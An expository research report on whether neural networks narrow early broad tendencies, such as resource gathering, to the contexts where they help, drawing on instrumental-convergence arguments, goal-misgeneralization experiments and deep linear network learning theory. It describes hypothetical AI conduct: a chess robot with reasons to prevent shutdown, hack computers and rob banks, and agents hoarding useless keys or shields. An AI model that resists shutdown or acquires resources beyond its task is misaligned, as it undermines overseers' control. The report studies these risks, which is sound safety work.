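# Whether neural networks narrow their early broad tendencies to the contexts where they pay off

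## The question and its terms

Some neural networks learn from coarse to fine. They first learn a pattern that holds across most of their training data and apply it even to cases where it fails, then learn those cases later, if at all. Writers on AI safety worry about behaviors that help with almost any goal, such as gathering resources, collecting information or staying in operation, which an AI system might show whatever its designers built it for. This report connects the two subjects by asking what happens when a network learns early in training to gather resources because doing so helps in most of its tasks. Further training might confine the behavior to the tasks where it helps, or the network might keep gathering resources in the others too.

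The habit is ordinary competence if the network uses it only on the tasks where it is useful. If the habit spreads to other tasks, it is a small version of the behavior that the safety literature warns about, and it can arise without anyone designing it.

### Training, reward and shared weights

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent is the usual procedure for setting them. A program measures how far the network's outputs fall short of what its designers asked for, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the shortfall, makes all those changes at once, and repeats, often millions of times. Each step improves the network slightly on the current examples without taking later steps into account, and the network's final behavior is the cumulative result of these steps.

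In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in a real or simulated world and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did. It is rarely clear from the score which action deserved the credit, so the update strengthens roughly whatever computations came before a good result. *Shard Theory*, an overview of a research program on how learned values arise from reinforcement, illustrates this with a thought experiment about an infant who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. A crude credit rule strengthens everything that was active in the preceding half-minute, including both the useful reach and random twitches. The twitches then fade because they come before failures as readily as before successes, while the reach continues to be strengthened. The paper intends this as a parallel to how networks learn.

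A network trained on many tasks uses the same weights for all of them, so a change that follows success in one task also alters behavior in the others. If a habit helps in only one task, training on the rest may well weaken it again. A habit that helps in most tasks grows stronger because the changes from those tasks add up.

A *context* is a kind of situation the network can be in, such as a particular training task or type of prompt. A *broad tendency* is a behavior the network shows across many contexts, whether or not it helps in each.

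### Convergent tendencies

The idea that very different AI systems would behave alike in certain respects owes much to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a robot built to win at chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) pointed out that the robot can't play chess once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The argument assumes, as he said in the 2009 talk, that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely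 to accomplish its goal. He applies it equally to systems built from neural networks and from theorem provers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. His thesis holds that some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources.

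Bostrom also qualified the thesis in ways that later summaries often omit. Information has no instrumental value if it will never affect a decision. Similarly, a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain once it has attached itself to a rock and has little further use for it. An agent that can't easily acquire resources, or turn them into something useful, may often find that more of them aren't worth the effort. Gallow, a critic of the thesis, tested it in *Instrumental Divergence* by applying decision theory to agents with randomly selected desires. The biases he found include a bias toward choices that leave less to chance and another toward keeping one's present desires.

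Omohundro and Bostrom both start from an agent that reasons about means and ends, but a network can arrive at similar behavior without such reasoning. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use the rule of thumb that, other things equal, a network is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. They observe that many real-world tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them. The same reinforcement would strengthen something simpler than a goal, such as "when there is material within reach, pick it up." This is a *heuristic*, a learned response that runs without any calculation of its consequences. Shard theory starts from elements about as simple as this. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes it as the view that values are influences on decisions,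 each activated by particular contexts.

A *convergent tendency* is a broad tendency toward something useful for most goals, such as resources, information or continued operation. It may rest on planning or on a heuristic. Bostrom disliked the word *drive* because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, for example, but nobody says they have a drive to do so. In this report, a *drive* is a convergent tendency that persists in contexts where it serves no current task. This definition is narrower than Omohundro's. Under it, even his chess robot has no drive toward money if it reasons well, because it would seek money only for chess and would stop when more money no longer helped it win more games.

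### An agent in a builder's yard

Suppose an agent trains on a hundred tasks in a simulated builder's yard and can spend time at the start of each one collecting extra timber. In ninety of the tasks the extra timber helps, because a bridge needs more planks than the drawing showed or a shed needs a second door. In the other ten, such as carrying a message across the yard before a bell rings, collecting timber only makes the agent late. Collecting it adds 2 points of reward in each of the ninety tasks and subtracts 3 in each of the other ten.

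An agent that always collects timber scores an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 points more per task than one that never collects it. An agent that collects timber only where it helps scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points more. Learning all ten exceptions therefore adds 0.3 points per task, a fifth of what always collecting already earns. These figures are invented, but applying a behavior everywhere captures most of the possible gain whenever the behavior helps in nearly all tasks and misapplying it loses only moderately more than applying it well gains.

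Each of the ten tasks is an *exception*, a context in which the broad tendency is the wrong response. *Overgeneralization* is applying a learned pattern to cases where it is wrong, as an agent does if it collects timber in these tasks. *Differentiation* is learning finer distinctions, so that behavior comes to differ between contexts. An agent differentiates if it at first treats message-carrying and bridge-building alike and later treats them differently.

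In mathematical theories of the order in which networks learn, a *mode* is one independent pattern linking a set of inputs to a set of outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique for splitting a table of numbers into separate components, finds the modes in the training data. A mode's *singular value* is its strength in those data, and it determines how fast a deep linear network (a simplified network whose layers only multiply and add) learns the mode. In the yard, "collect timber" would be a strong mode and "except when carrying messages" a weak one.

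*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a real counterpart to this example. An agent in a maze earned reward for each chest it opened, and needed a key for each one. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so more keys always meant more reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This is overgeneralization with no chance of differentiation, since the agent had never trained in a maze with spare keys.

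*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows what can happen when such cases do appear in training. In its experiment, an agent collected apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. A collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps collected too many shields and too few apples in longer episodes. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps encountered situations in which no monsters remained, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200 steps.

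### Three outcomes

The yard agent's *default* is what it does when given a task unlike any of its hundred. Once more training no longer improves the agent's scores, its habit could be in any of three states, each with its own distinguishing signs.

1. *Narrowed everywhere.* The agent leaves the timber alone in the ten exceptions, and also in unfamiliar tasks where timber is plainly useless.
2. *Persistent everywhere.* The agent still collects timber in the ten exceptions, at a cost in reward, and does the same in unfamiliar tasks.
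3. *Narrowed in training, back by default.* The agent leaves the timber alone in the ten exceptions but collects it in unfamiliar tasks where it is plainly useless.

Training scores will reveal a habit that persists everywhere, but they cannot distinguish full narrowing from a habit that comes back by default, because both agents behave perfectly in the yard. Only unfamiliar tasks can do that, and the word "plainly" matters in choosing them. If an agent knows nothing about a new task except that timber helped in ninety of the last hundred, it ought to collect some. When collecting gains 2 if timber helps and loses 3 if it doesn't, it is the better bet whenever the chance that timber helps exceeds 60%, so collecting under those conditions is not evidence of a drive. The test therefore has to include cues that timber will not help this time, and they must be of a kind the agent has already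 shown it can use.

The test tasks must also be ones in which following the habit leads to different behavior from pursuing the task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares a true goal, collecting chests, with a proxy goal that also rewards collecting keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals mostly lead to similar behavior, because an agent that values keys for themselves still goes on to the chests. Even a thousand such levels would reveal almost nothing about which goal an agent had learned. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the behavior differs, because the agent that values keys makes long detours for them and reaches the chests late.

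A test that requires no detour can detect even a faint preference. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language-model agent in grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which ran past a key that opened nothing. The agent made 75% of its non-optimal moves toward useless keys. The paper conjectures that this may be because keys are associated with progress in the games described in its training text. But a preference that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of a drive. Bostrom noted that even an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources without limit if it had to give up nothing to get them, even just to recount the paperclips. The length of the detour an agent will take to reach a useless key is more informative.

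Real agents will often fall between the three states. The yard agent might learn seven exceptions out of ten, or collect a little timber where it used to collect a lot. Reporting a rate for each task would therefore describe its behavior better than assigning it to one state.

### Narrowed, or never broad

An agent that collects timber only where it helps may have learned to do so in one of two ways. It may have collected timber everywhere early in training and later stopped in tasks where timber did not help. Or it may have learned to collect timber when building bridges, then separately when building sheds, and never collected it while carrying messages. The finished agents can look identical, but comparing copies saved during training distinguishes them. If the agent narrowed its behavior, the early copies collect timber in tasks where it does not help and the late copies do not. An agent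 that was never broad shows no such rise and fall.

The shield experiment does not show whether an agent narrowed an early broad habit, because it compares separate agents after training. Longer episodes led to a better result, but the agent with 100-step episodes may or may not have hoarded shields for a while first. This history matters because only an agent that once had the broad habit could still retain some of it beneath the exceptions it learned later.

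### Heuristic, or planned goal

Persistence can also have more than one cause. Ngo and colleagues say a network plans toward a goal when it regularly predicts the outcomes of its possible actions and chooses among them based on whether those predictions match outcomes it favors. A heuristic involves no such prediction. An experimenter can test which is at work by changing what the behavior leads to. If the timber now crumbles when touched, an agent following a heuristic will keep reaching for it, at least until further training weakens the response. A planner that understands the change will give up or find timber elsewhere by a route it has never used.

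The maze agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the screen displayed in the top right corner, and left the remaining chests shut. It seems to have been responding to the sight of a key, though a planner that misunderstood how the screen works might make the same mistake.

Planners also differ in whether they value something as a means or as an end. The chess robot values money as a means. Another planner might come to value money as an end, and would keep acquiring it after the last game of chess. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a simple case in which an agent optimizes a reward function that only slightly confuses means and ends, and performs very badly on the true one. A timber-collecting heuristic makes the yard agent late with its message, whereas a planner that values timber for its own sake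 will look for ways to get more, including ways that no task in the yard ever rewarded.

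## Why deep networks learn a broad pattern first and overapply it

Gradient descent with small enough steps lowers a network's error at every step, yet the network can pass through a stage in which its answers in some contexts get steadily worse. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out when this happens in one simple kind of network. They wanted to explain how children learn about animals and plants, and why children sometimes hold beliefs they can't have picked up from experience, such as that worms have bones. The same mathematics applies if contexts replace the animals and behaviors replace their properties.

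### The network and its data

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output the item's properties, such as the ability to fly. Its input x is a list of numbers that identifies the item, and the target y is a list of the item's true properties. A first layer of weights, W₁, turns x into the activity of some hidden units. A second layer, W₂, turns that activity into a prediction ŷ:

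ŷ = W₂W₁x

Because the network is linear, a shallow network whose single layer of weights equals the product W₂W₁ would make identical predictions. The extra layer therefore changes how the network learns, but not what it can represent. In *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, a summary of his dissertation, Saxe explains that this is why he studies such networks, because any difference between them and a shallow network must come from depth alone.

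After each item, gradient descent nudges both layers so as to reduce the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between y and ŷ. If the nudges are small, the network sees many items before its weights change much, and only averages over the data matter. Two tables hold these averages. The input correlation matrix, Σˣ, records how far the inputs resemble one another. The input-output correlation matrix, Σʸˣ, has a row for each property and a column for each input, and records how strongly the two go together. Saxe and colleagues assume *whitened* inputs, which means that no item's input resembles any other's. Σˣ then drops out, and the average change in the weights is

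τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σʸˣ − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σʸˣ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

where t counts passes through the data and τ is a constant that shrinks as the learning rate rises. The bracket is the part of the data that the network has yet to learn. Each layer changes in proportion to that remainder multiplied by the weights of the *other* layer, and most of what follows comes from this multiplication.

Singular value decomposition splits Σʸˣ into modes, each with a pattern over the items, a pattern over the properties and a singular value s. The paper's small example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (the canary flies, the salmon swims). The strongest mode is shared by all four items. The next separates animals from plants, and the two weakest separate the canary from the salmon and the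 oak from the rose.

### How fast a mode grows

When the weights start out small, the modes hardly interfere with one another, and it is possible to follow each by itself. Let c be the strength with which the first layer carries a mode and d the strength with which the second layer carries it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in their *Supplementary Information*, derive

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd).

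Small random weights make c and d roughly equal. The strength of the mode in the whole network, a = cd, then follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The mode's growth depends on how much of it the network still lacks, s − a, and also on how much it already has, a. A mode that starts near zero therefore stays there for a while, then rises quickly, and levels off at s. If its strength at the start is ε, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

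a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/ε)

The time a mode needs to come within ε of its final value is approximately

t ≈ (τ/s)·ln(s/ε).

The time is inversely proportional to the singular value, apart from a slowly varying logarithm, so a mode a third as strong takes almost three times as long. Making ε smaller lengthens the wait before the rise but not the rise itself. This is why learning in these networks looks like a series of stages.

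In the shallow network there is no second layer to multiply by. The strength b of a mode follows τ db/dt = s − b, and from a start at zero this gives

b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

The fraction in the bracket is the same for every mode, strong or weak, so the shallow network never learns the broad pattern without the exceptions. Halfway through training, it has learned half of every mode, and each of its predictions is half the correct value.

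### Why broad distinctions are strong modes

So far the mathematics shows only that the network learns strong modes first. To show that broad distinctions tend to be the strong ones, Saxe and colleagues used a model of hierarchical data that mimics evolution. Each property starts at the top of a family tree as a yes or no, with equal probability. It then passes down the branches, with a small chance of flipping on each one. The items are the tips of the tree. When this is repeated for many properties, items with a recent common ancestor end up more alike than distantly related ones.

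The modes of such data follow the branches of the tree, and their singular values decrease from top to bottom. A mode near the top divides all the items into large groups that differ in many properties, while one near the bottom involves only a few items. If every fork has the same number of branches, the time needed to learn a level grows exponentially with its distance from the top.

Simple counting shows the same thing in the canary example. The table of four items and seven properties has a 1 for each property an item has, twelve in all, so its sum of squares is also twelve. Each mode's squared singular value is its share of that sum. The mode common to all the items accounts for seven of the twelve, the division into animals and plants for three, and each of the two finest distinctions for one.

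However, a network can learn a narrower distinction before a broader one. Saxe and colleagues also consider trees in which categories at a middle level, such as birds and fish, are sharply opposed. The distinction between these categories then has a larger singular value than the broader distinction above it, so the network learns it sooner. An agent in training could likewise learn an exception early if the exception required it to reverse its usual behavior in many ways at once.

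### Salmon that can fly

The network's prediction for one property of one item is a sum over modes. Each contributes its current strength a(t), multiplied by the item's place in its pattern over items and by the property's place in its pattern over properties. For the property "can fly" and the item "salmon", on a scale where a true property ends at 1, the final contributions are:

- +1/4 from the mode common to all living things, since one item in four flies;
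- +1/4 from the mode that separates animals from plants, since the only flier is an animal;
- −1/2 from the mode that separates the canary from the salmon.

The contributions add up to 0, which is correct, but the positive ones belong to stronger modes, which the network learns earlier. The prediction that salmon fly therefore rises toward 1/2 and falls only when the network learns to tell the canary from the salmon. The prediction that oaks fly rises toward 1/4 with the common mode and falls sooner, when the network separates animals from plants.

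Saxe and colleagues call these passing errors illusory correlations. They can arise wherever the modes behind a prediction differ in sign, so they are common even though the data never change. When the singular values of two successive modes differ by a small amount Δ, the error lasts for roughly τΔ·ln(s/ε)/s². The total error over all items and properties never rises during this time, but gradient descent takes the fastest route to reducing it, which sometimes increases the error on a particular item. In the shallow network, all the contributions grow in step, and Saxe and colleagues prove that every prediction moves only toward its final value.

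### Two contexts with one difference

Suppose an agent trains in two contexts, A and B. Four behaviors are correct in both, "gather more" is correct only in A, and "stop when done" is correct only in B. The targets are 1 for a correct behavior and 0 for an incorrect one, and the inputs for A and B are whitened. The table's entries are sums over the two contexts. Using averages instead would only change the unit of time.

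This table has two modes. The *shared mode* treats A and B alike and has a singular value of 3. The *contrast mode* sets A against B, links A to "gather more" and B to "stop when done", and has a singular value of 1. The predictions are

- "gather more" in A: a₁/6 + a₂/2
- "gather more" in B: a₁/6 − a₂/2

where a₁ is the strength of the shared mode, on its way to 3, and a₂ that of the contrast mode, on its way to 1. Each of the four common behaviors has the prediction a₁/3 in both contexts.

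If both modes start at a strength of 0.001, the shared mode reaches half its final value at about 1.33τ and the contrast mode at about 3.45τ. Putting the S-shaped curve into the formulas gives these predictions:

| Time | Common behaviors | "Gather more" in A (target 1) | "Gather more" in B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.5τ | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 2τ | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
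| 3τ | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 4τ | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 5τ | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The network's prediction for "gather more" in B peaks at about 0.465, close to 2τ, and then falls to 0. Until the peak, the network hardly distinguishes the contexts and has learned that gathering goes with being in training at all. After the peak, it learns to tell the contexts apart. A shallow network trained on the same data would predict 0 for "gather more" in B throughout, because the two contributions would always cancel.

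By 2τ the total squared error has fallen by 91%. Someone watching only that figure might stop training then and end up with a network that tends to gather almost as much in B as in A.

The shared mode never weakens. Its contribution of +1/2 in B remains at the end of training, and the contrast mode cancels it with −1/2, which matters for contexts the network has never met. The 0.465 is only a prediction, and what the agent does also depends on how it chooses between behaviors. If it always performed whichever of "gather more" and "stop when done" had the higher value, it would choose correctly in B throughout training, though by a tiny margin at first. If it picked behaviors at random in proportion to their values, it would gather in B nearly half the time at 2τ. When a behavior is right in exactly half of the contexts, the broad pattern can at most bring the choice close to even odds.

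### What the contexts must have in common

The builder's yard is less evenly divided, since collecting timber is right in ninety tasks and wrong in ten. Suppose the same four other behaviors are right in all hundred tasks, the inputs are again whitened, and the target for collecting is 1 in the ninety tasks and 0 in the ten. The two singular values are about 22 and 2.7. When the network has learned the stronger, broad mode but little of the weaker one, it predicts collecting at about 0.93 in the ninety tasks and about 0.75 in the ten exceptions. At this stage, an agent that acts on any value above 0.5 would collect timber even when the bell is about to ring. From the same starting strength as before, the weaker mode takes about six times as long as the stronger to reach half its final value. The broad mode already accounts for more than 98% of the table's sum of squares, so little error is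 left to drive the correction.

How far a network overgeneralizes depends on what else its contexts share. With A and B, cutting the common behaviors from four to one lowers the singular value of the shared mode from 3 to about 1.7, and the prediction for "gather more" in B then peaks at about 0.35. With no common behaviors, one mode links A to "gather more" and another links B to "stop when done". Neither mode affects predictions in the other context, so the prediction for "gather more" in B stays at 0 throughout, apart from traces of the random initial weights.

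Shared weights are therefore not enough to cause overgeneralization. In this last case, both contexts share the same hidden units and both layers, yet training in A does not change behavior in B. In the yard example, if collecting timber were the network's *only* output, the table would have one row and so one mode, and that mode would exclude the ten exceptions from the start. The other behaviors, which are right in every task, lead the network to treat all hundred tasks as one kind and to collect timber in all of them.

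The analysis so far assumes that the inputs for different contexts don't resemble each other, but in practice they usually do. Similar inputs can also cause overgeneralization, even in a shallow network. Suppose that A and B share no behaviors but their inputs have a correlation of 0.8. Under the single-layer equation, "gather more" in B then rises to about 0.34 before falling back to 0. The proof that shallow networks never show illusory correlations depends on whitened inputs, so the contrast between deep and shallow networks would be less sharp in most applications than in theory.

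A network also corrects an overapplied pattern more slowly when the contexts it must tell apart look alike. In one example, Saxe and colleagues train a deep linear network to report how much wider than tall a rectangle is. This is harder when width and height rise and fall together, because most rectangles are then nearly square and the useful difference is small. The learning time grows in proportion to (1 − ρ)^(−3/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two sides, so raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 makes learning take about 32 times as long. An agent in the yard would face the same difficulty if a message-carrying task looked like a bridge-building task except for a small bell in one corner. It would learn the exception slowly even if the exception mattered a good deal to its reward.

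### What the solution assumes

The equations hold exactly only when the initial weights are small and the two layers are about equally strong in each mode, and few working networks meet these conditions. If the modes in the example with A and B start at 0.1 instead of 0.001, "gather more" in B peaks at only about 0.24, because the contrast mode needs to grow much less.

Small initial weights also represent a network that has not yet learned anything. Saxe and colleagues warn that their solution does not describe a network that has already learned a lot when training begins, because its layers may be unequal and its modes entangled. The solution therefore cannot be applied directly to a language model that has read much of the internet and is now being trained further on a narrower task.

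The equations assume that the network minimizes squared error, though many networks use other measures. They also assume that the learning rate is low enough that no single example moves the weights far, and that the data stay the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning the data change, because the agent's behavior helps determine what it encounters. For example, an agent that stops for timber in every task will see a lot of timber and deliver few messages on time. It might learn the exceptions later than the equations suggest, or sooner if the penalty for lateness is large enough.

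The number of layers is less of a restriction, as long as the network has at least two layers of weights. Saxe and colleagues extend the analysis to linear networks of any depth and find that additional layers slow learning modestly but preserve both the stages and the illusory correlations.

### Saddles and nonlinear networks

The networks used in practice are nonlinear. Their hidden units apply a further function to what they receive, such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In an earlier simulation, a nonlinear network learned to separate animals from plants first and individual species last, and Saxe and colleagues proposed their solution for linear networks to explain this order. The nonlinear case has no comparable exact solution, but theorists have made progress by studying where training slows down.

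Gradient descent slows near *saddle points*, where the error surface is level but rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. The slope it follows is zero at a saddle point and very small nearby. A network whose weights are all zero is at a saddle point, and so is the network in the two-context example when it has fully learned the shared mode but none of the contrast mode. In *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, training passes near one saddle point after another, and the error plateaus near each one and drops rapidly in between.

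*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains this behavior in the same way for several kinds of network. The explanation relies on two facts about networks made of interchangeable units. First, if a small network has reached a point where training stops, a larger network can imitate it, for instance by keeping its spare units at zero, and training will stop there too. The larger network's saddles therefore include the best solutions available to smaller networks. Second, if two units have equal weights, gradient descent changes both in the same way, so they stay equal and act as one unit. A large network can therefore behave like a small one for a long stretch of training. When it leaves a saddle, it tends to bring one or a few more units into effective use, then settles for a time on the best solution those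 units allow.

Zhang and colleagues trace the stages of learning to different causes in different networks. In linear networks, the stages come from the data, because weights near zero grow exponentially along each mode at a rate set by its singular value. If the singular values are 3 and 1 and the weights start at around 0.001, those along the weaker mode will still be around 0.01 when those along the stronger mode reach about 1. In a simplified form of self-attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words in a text to one another, the stages come from the random initial weights. The unit with the most favorable initial weights grows explosively while the others lag. Simulations support this: when all the singular values were made equal, the later plateaus disappeared in the linear network, which learned everything at once, but persisted in the attention network.

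An attention network can learn in stages even if its data contain no strong and weak patterns, so plateaus in its training curve do not by themselves show that it learned a broad tendency before the exceptions. In this theory, a simple solution is one that needs few units. It need not be broad, because a single unit might serve a habit confined to one context. In the example with A and B, the simple solution is also the broad one because one unit is enough to treat the two contexts alike, and telling them apart takes a second.

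Zhang and colleagues describe several limits to their theory. The results about imitation and equal units hold for networks of any depth, including ReLU networks. But their analysis of how training moves from saddle to saddle is partly heuristic and covers only certain networks with two layers of weights. For deeper networks they offer simulations and a conjecture. Large random initial weights generally prevent the effect. Units that use the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve, probably prevent it too, because the weights line up along one pattern early on but nothing then guides them toward the next saddle. Other researchers have observed learning in stages under reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their theory can be extended to that setting.

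Work on deep nonlinear networks has so far concentrated on how training leaves the first saddle, the one at zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that in the fastest direction of escape, a single pattern increasingly dominates the later layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value of the weights is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as the others, a factor that reaches 2 at the sixteenth layer. Learning one pattern at a time requires this kind of start. Bantzis and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that the network then visits a series of saddles.

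Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied deep networks with smooth units and a single output. The time to escape the saddle is inversely proportional to the strength of the overall correlation between input and target, much as the singular value determines the learning speed in a linear network. When the target combined several features, they all grew together rather than one by one, in proportions fixed before training began. This agrees with the linear theory, in which a table with one row has only one mode. The stages in the two-context example therefore don't follow from depth and small initial weights alone. They also require either several outputs or a later stage of training that the analysis of the first escape doesn't cover.

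A network can also be slow to learn a simple pattern. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) examine sparse parity, a task in which the right answer depends on whether an even or an odd number of a few chosen inputs are negative. A small network can represent the rule once someone has picked out the relevant inputs, but finding them by gradient descent is much harder because no single input correlates with the answer. Singh and colleagues prove that the search can require a far greater variety of hidden units than the finished rule does. Some exceptions to a broad tendency may be hard to learn for the same reason. For example, timber might be useless only when the bell is silent and the gate is open, or when the bell is ringing and the gate is shut. Neither cue is informative by itself, so the agent may go on collecting timber long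 after it has learned exceptions that depend on a single cue.

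## Does narrowing erase the broad tendency or only override it?

In the example with contexts A and B, the shared mode keeps its full strength to the end of training, and the contrast mode only cancels its +1/2 for "gather more" in B. Training could not delete that +1/2 without removing the shared mode, which the network also needs for the four common behaviors in both contexts.

Tests in B cannot reveal the canceled tendency, but an experimenter could zero out the direction in the network's hidden layer that carries the contrast mode. "Gather more" in B would then return to 1/2, and the common behaviors would stay at 1. Without that intervention, the experimenter could look for the tendency only in a context the network was not trained on.

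### What an unfamiliar context gets

Suppose the input for a new context is half the input for A plus half the input for B. The contrast mode contributes nothing, because the contributions from A and B cancel, while the shared mode contributes as much as it does in A. The prediction for "gather more" therefore reaches 0.5 when the network learns the shared mode, and it stays there throughout the later training that removes gathering from B.

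The shallow network from the same example also ends up with the 0.5, though it never predicted any gathering in B at any stage, so the value doesn't depend on an early, overgeneralizing phase. After training, both networks compute the same outputs from the same inputs. In linear networks that start from small weights, the default depends on what the new context shares with the old ones and how often gathering was correct in those, not on the order in which the network learned things. An agent can therefore have a broad default without ever having shown a broad habit in training.

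Most networks also have *bias terms*, adjustable numbers that they add regardless of the input. A bias term in the first layer works like an extra input that always equals 1. If A and B each have their own input plus this constant one, the trained network's weights for "gather more" are 2/3 on A's input, −1/3 on B's and 1/3 on the constant. These give the correct totals of 1 in A and 0 in B. A new context that shares only the constant with A and B gets 1/3 for "gather more", 1/3 for "stop when done" and 2/3 for each common behavior.

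Each of these defaults is two-thirds of the average target over A and B. With n contexts, the fraction is n/(n + 1), so it approaches 1 as training becomes more varied. In the builder's yard, where collecting timber is right in 90 tasks out of 100, a task unlike any of them gets a value of 0.9 × 100/101, or about 0.89. An agent that acts on any value above 0.5 would collect timber in that new task, even though it has learned to leave the timber alone in the ten tasks where collecting it is wrong. This is the third outcome described earlier, in which the habit narrows in training but returns by default in unfamiliar tasks.

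That calculation treats each exception as specific to its own task. Now suppose the ten exceptions share an input, a ringing bell that is absent from the other ninety tasks. Training from small weights then puts about 0.98 on the constant and −0.89 on the bell, so a new task gets 0.98 without a bell and 0.09 with one. The broad tendency is slightly stronger than before, but the correction now applies to new tasks that have a bell. Whether narrowing extends to an unfamiliar context thus depends on whether the exceptions share a cue that is also present there. English irregular verbs mostly lack such a cue, which is one reason people who know "went" and "ate" still add "-ed" to an invented verb.

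### Why generalization becomes more specific anyway

The persistence of the broad mode seems to conflict with another result of Saxe and colleagues. Children who learn that a canary is warm-blooded extend the fact to other animals, which psychologists call *inductive projection*. Younger children extend it further than older ones. Saxe and colleagues show that deep linear networks trained on hierarchical data also narrow their projections as they train.

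Their method is to teach a partly trained network one new fact, such as "a pine has property x", by changing only the weights that lead from the hidden layer to the new property. The rest of the network stays as it was. If hᵢ is the hidden activity for the pine and hⱼ the hidden activity for another item, the network then predicts property x for that item with strength

hⱼ·hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖²

which measures how much the two patterns of activity overlap. Each mode contributes to the hidden activity in proportion to √a, the square root of its current strength. Early in training only the broad modes have any strength, so the pine and the rose look nearly alike inside the network and the new property spreads to both. As the finer modes grow, the patterns separate and the property spreads less.

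In the two-context example, a new behavior taught in A carries over to B with strength (a₁ − a₂)/(a₁ + a₂). The strength is close to 1 while the network has only the shared mode, and falls to (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5 by the end.

Saxe and colleagues also treat the reverse case, in which the network learns that a new item has one familiar property ("a blick can move") and fills in the others. Only the weights from the new item to the hidden layer change. For an agent, this corresponds to learning that one familiar behavior is right in a new context. The last two columns of the table show the results of their formula for the two-context example.

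| Time | New behavior taught in A: strength in B | New context where "stop when done" is right: "gather more" | New context where a common behavior is right: "gather more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2τ | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 3τ | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 4τ | 0.60 | −0.38 | 0.50 |
| 5τ | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.50 |
| End | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The shared mode is within 2% of its full strength in every row, so the numbers fall only because the contrast mode grows. The two results are consistent, because projection narrows as a result of the network adding distinctions to the broad pattern without removing it.

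The last column stays constant because a common behavior is equally right in A and B, so learning that it is right in a new context engages only the shared mode. In the middle column, the one known fact about the new context relates to the distinction the network has learned, and the prediction for "gather more" changes from strongly positive to negative. A differentiated network therefore behaves more narrowly in new contexts, as long as something there engages the finer mode.

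### The average answer comes first

In these examples the default is close to the average correct answer in training. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call the best answer a network could give if it ignored its input the *optimal constant solution*. This is the average target for a network that minimizes squared error, and the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier.

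Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that learning often begins with this answer. Their task had eight inputs, each with three correct labels. Some labels were correct for several inputs and others for only one. Linear networks received abstract inputs, and convolutional networks, which are designed for images, received handwritten digits. Ten people saw pictures of planets and had to click the three plants that belonged to each. They trained for about an hour a day over three days, with full feedback after every attempt.

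Early in training, the linear networks, the convolutional networks and the people all chose the most widely shared labels too often, including for inputs where those labels were wrong. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. Linear networks without bias terms learned the task without going through this phase, so the task itself does not make the mistake inevitable.

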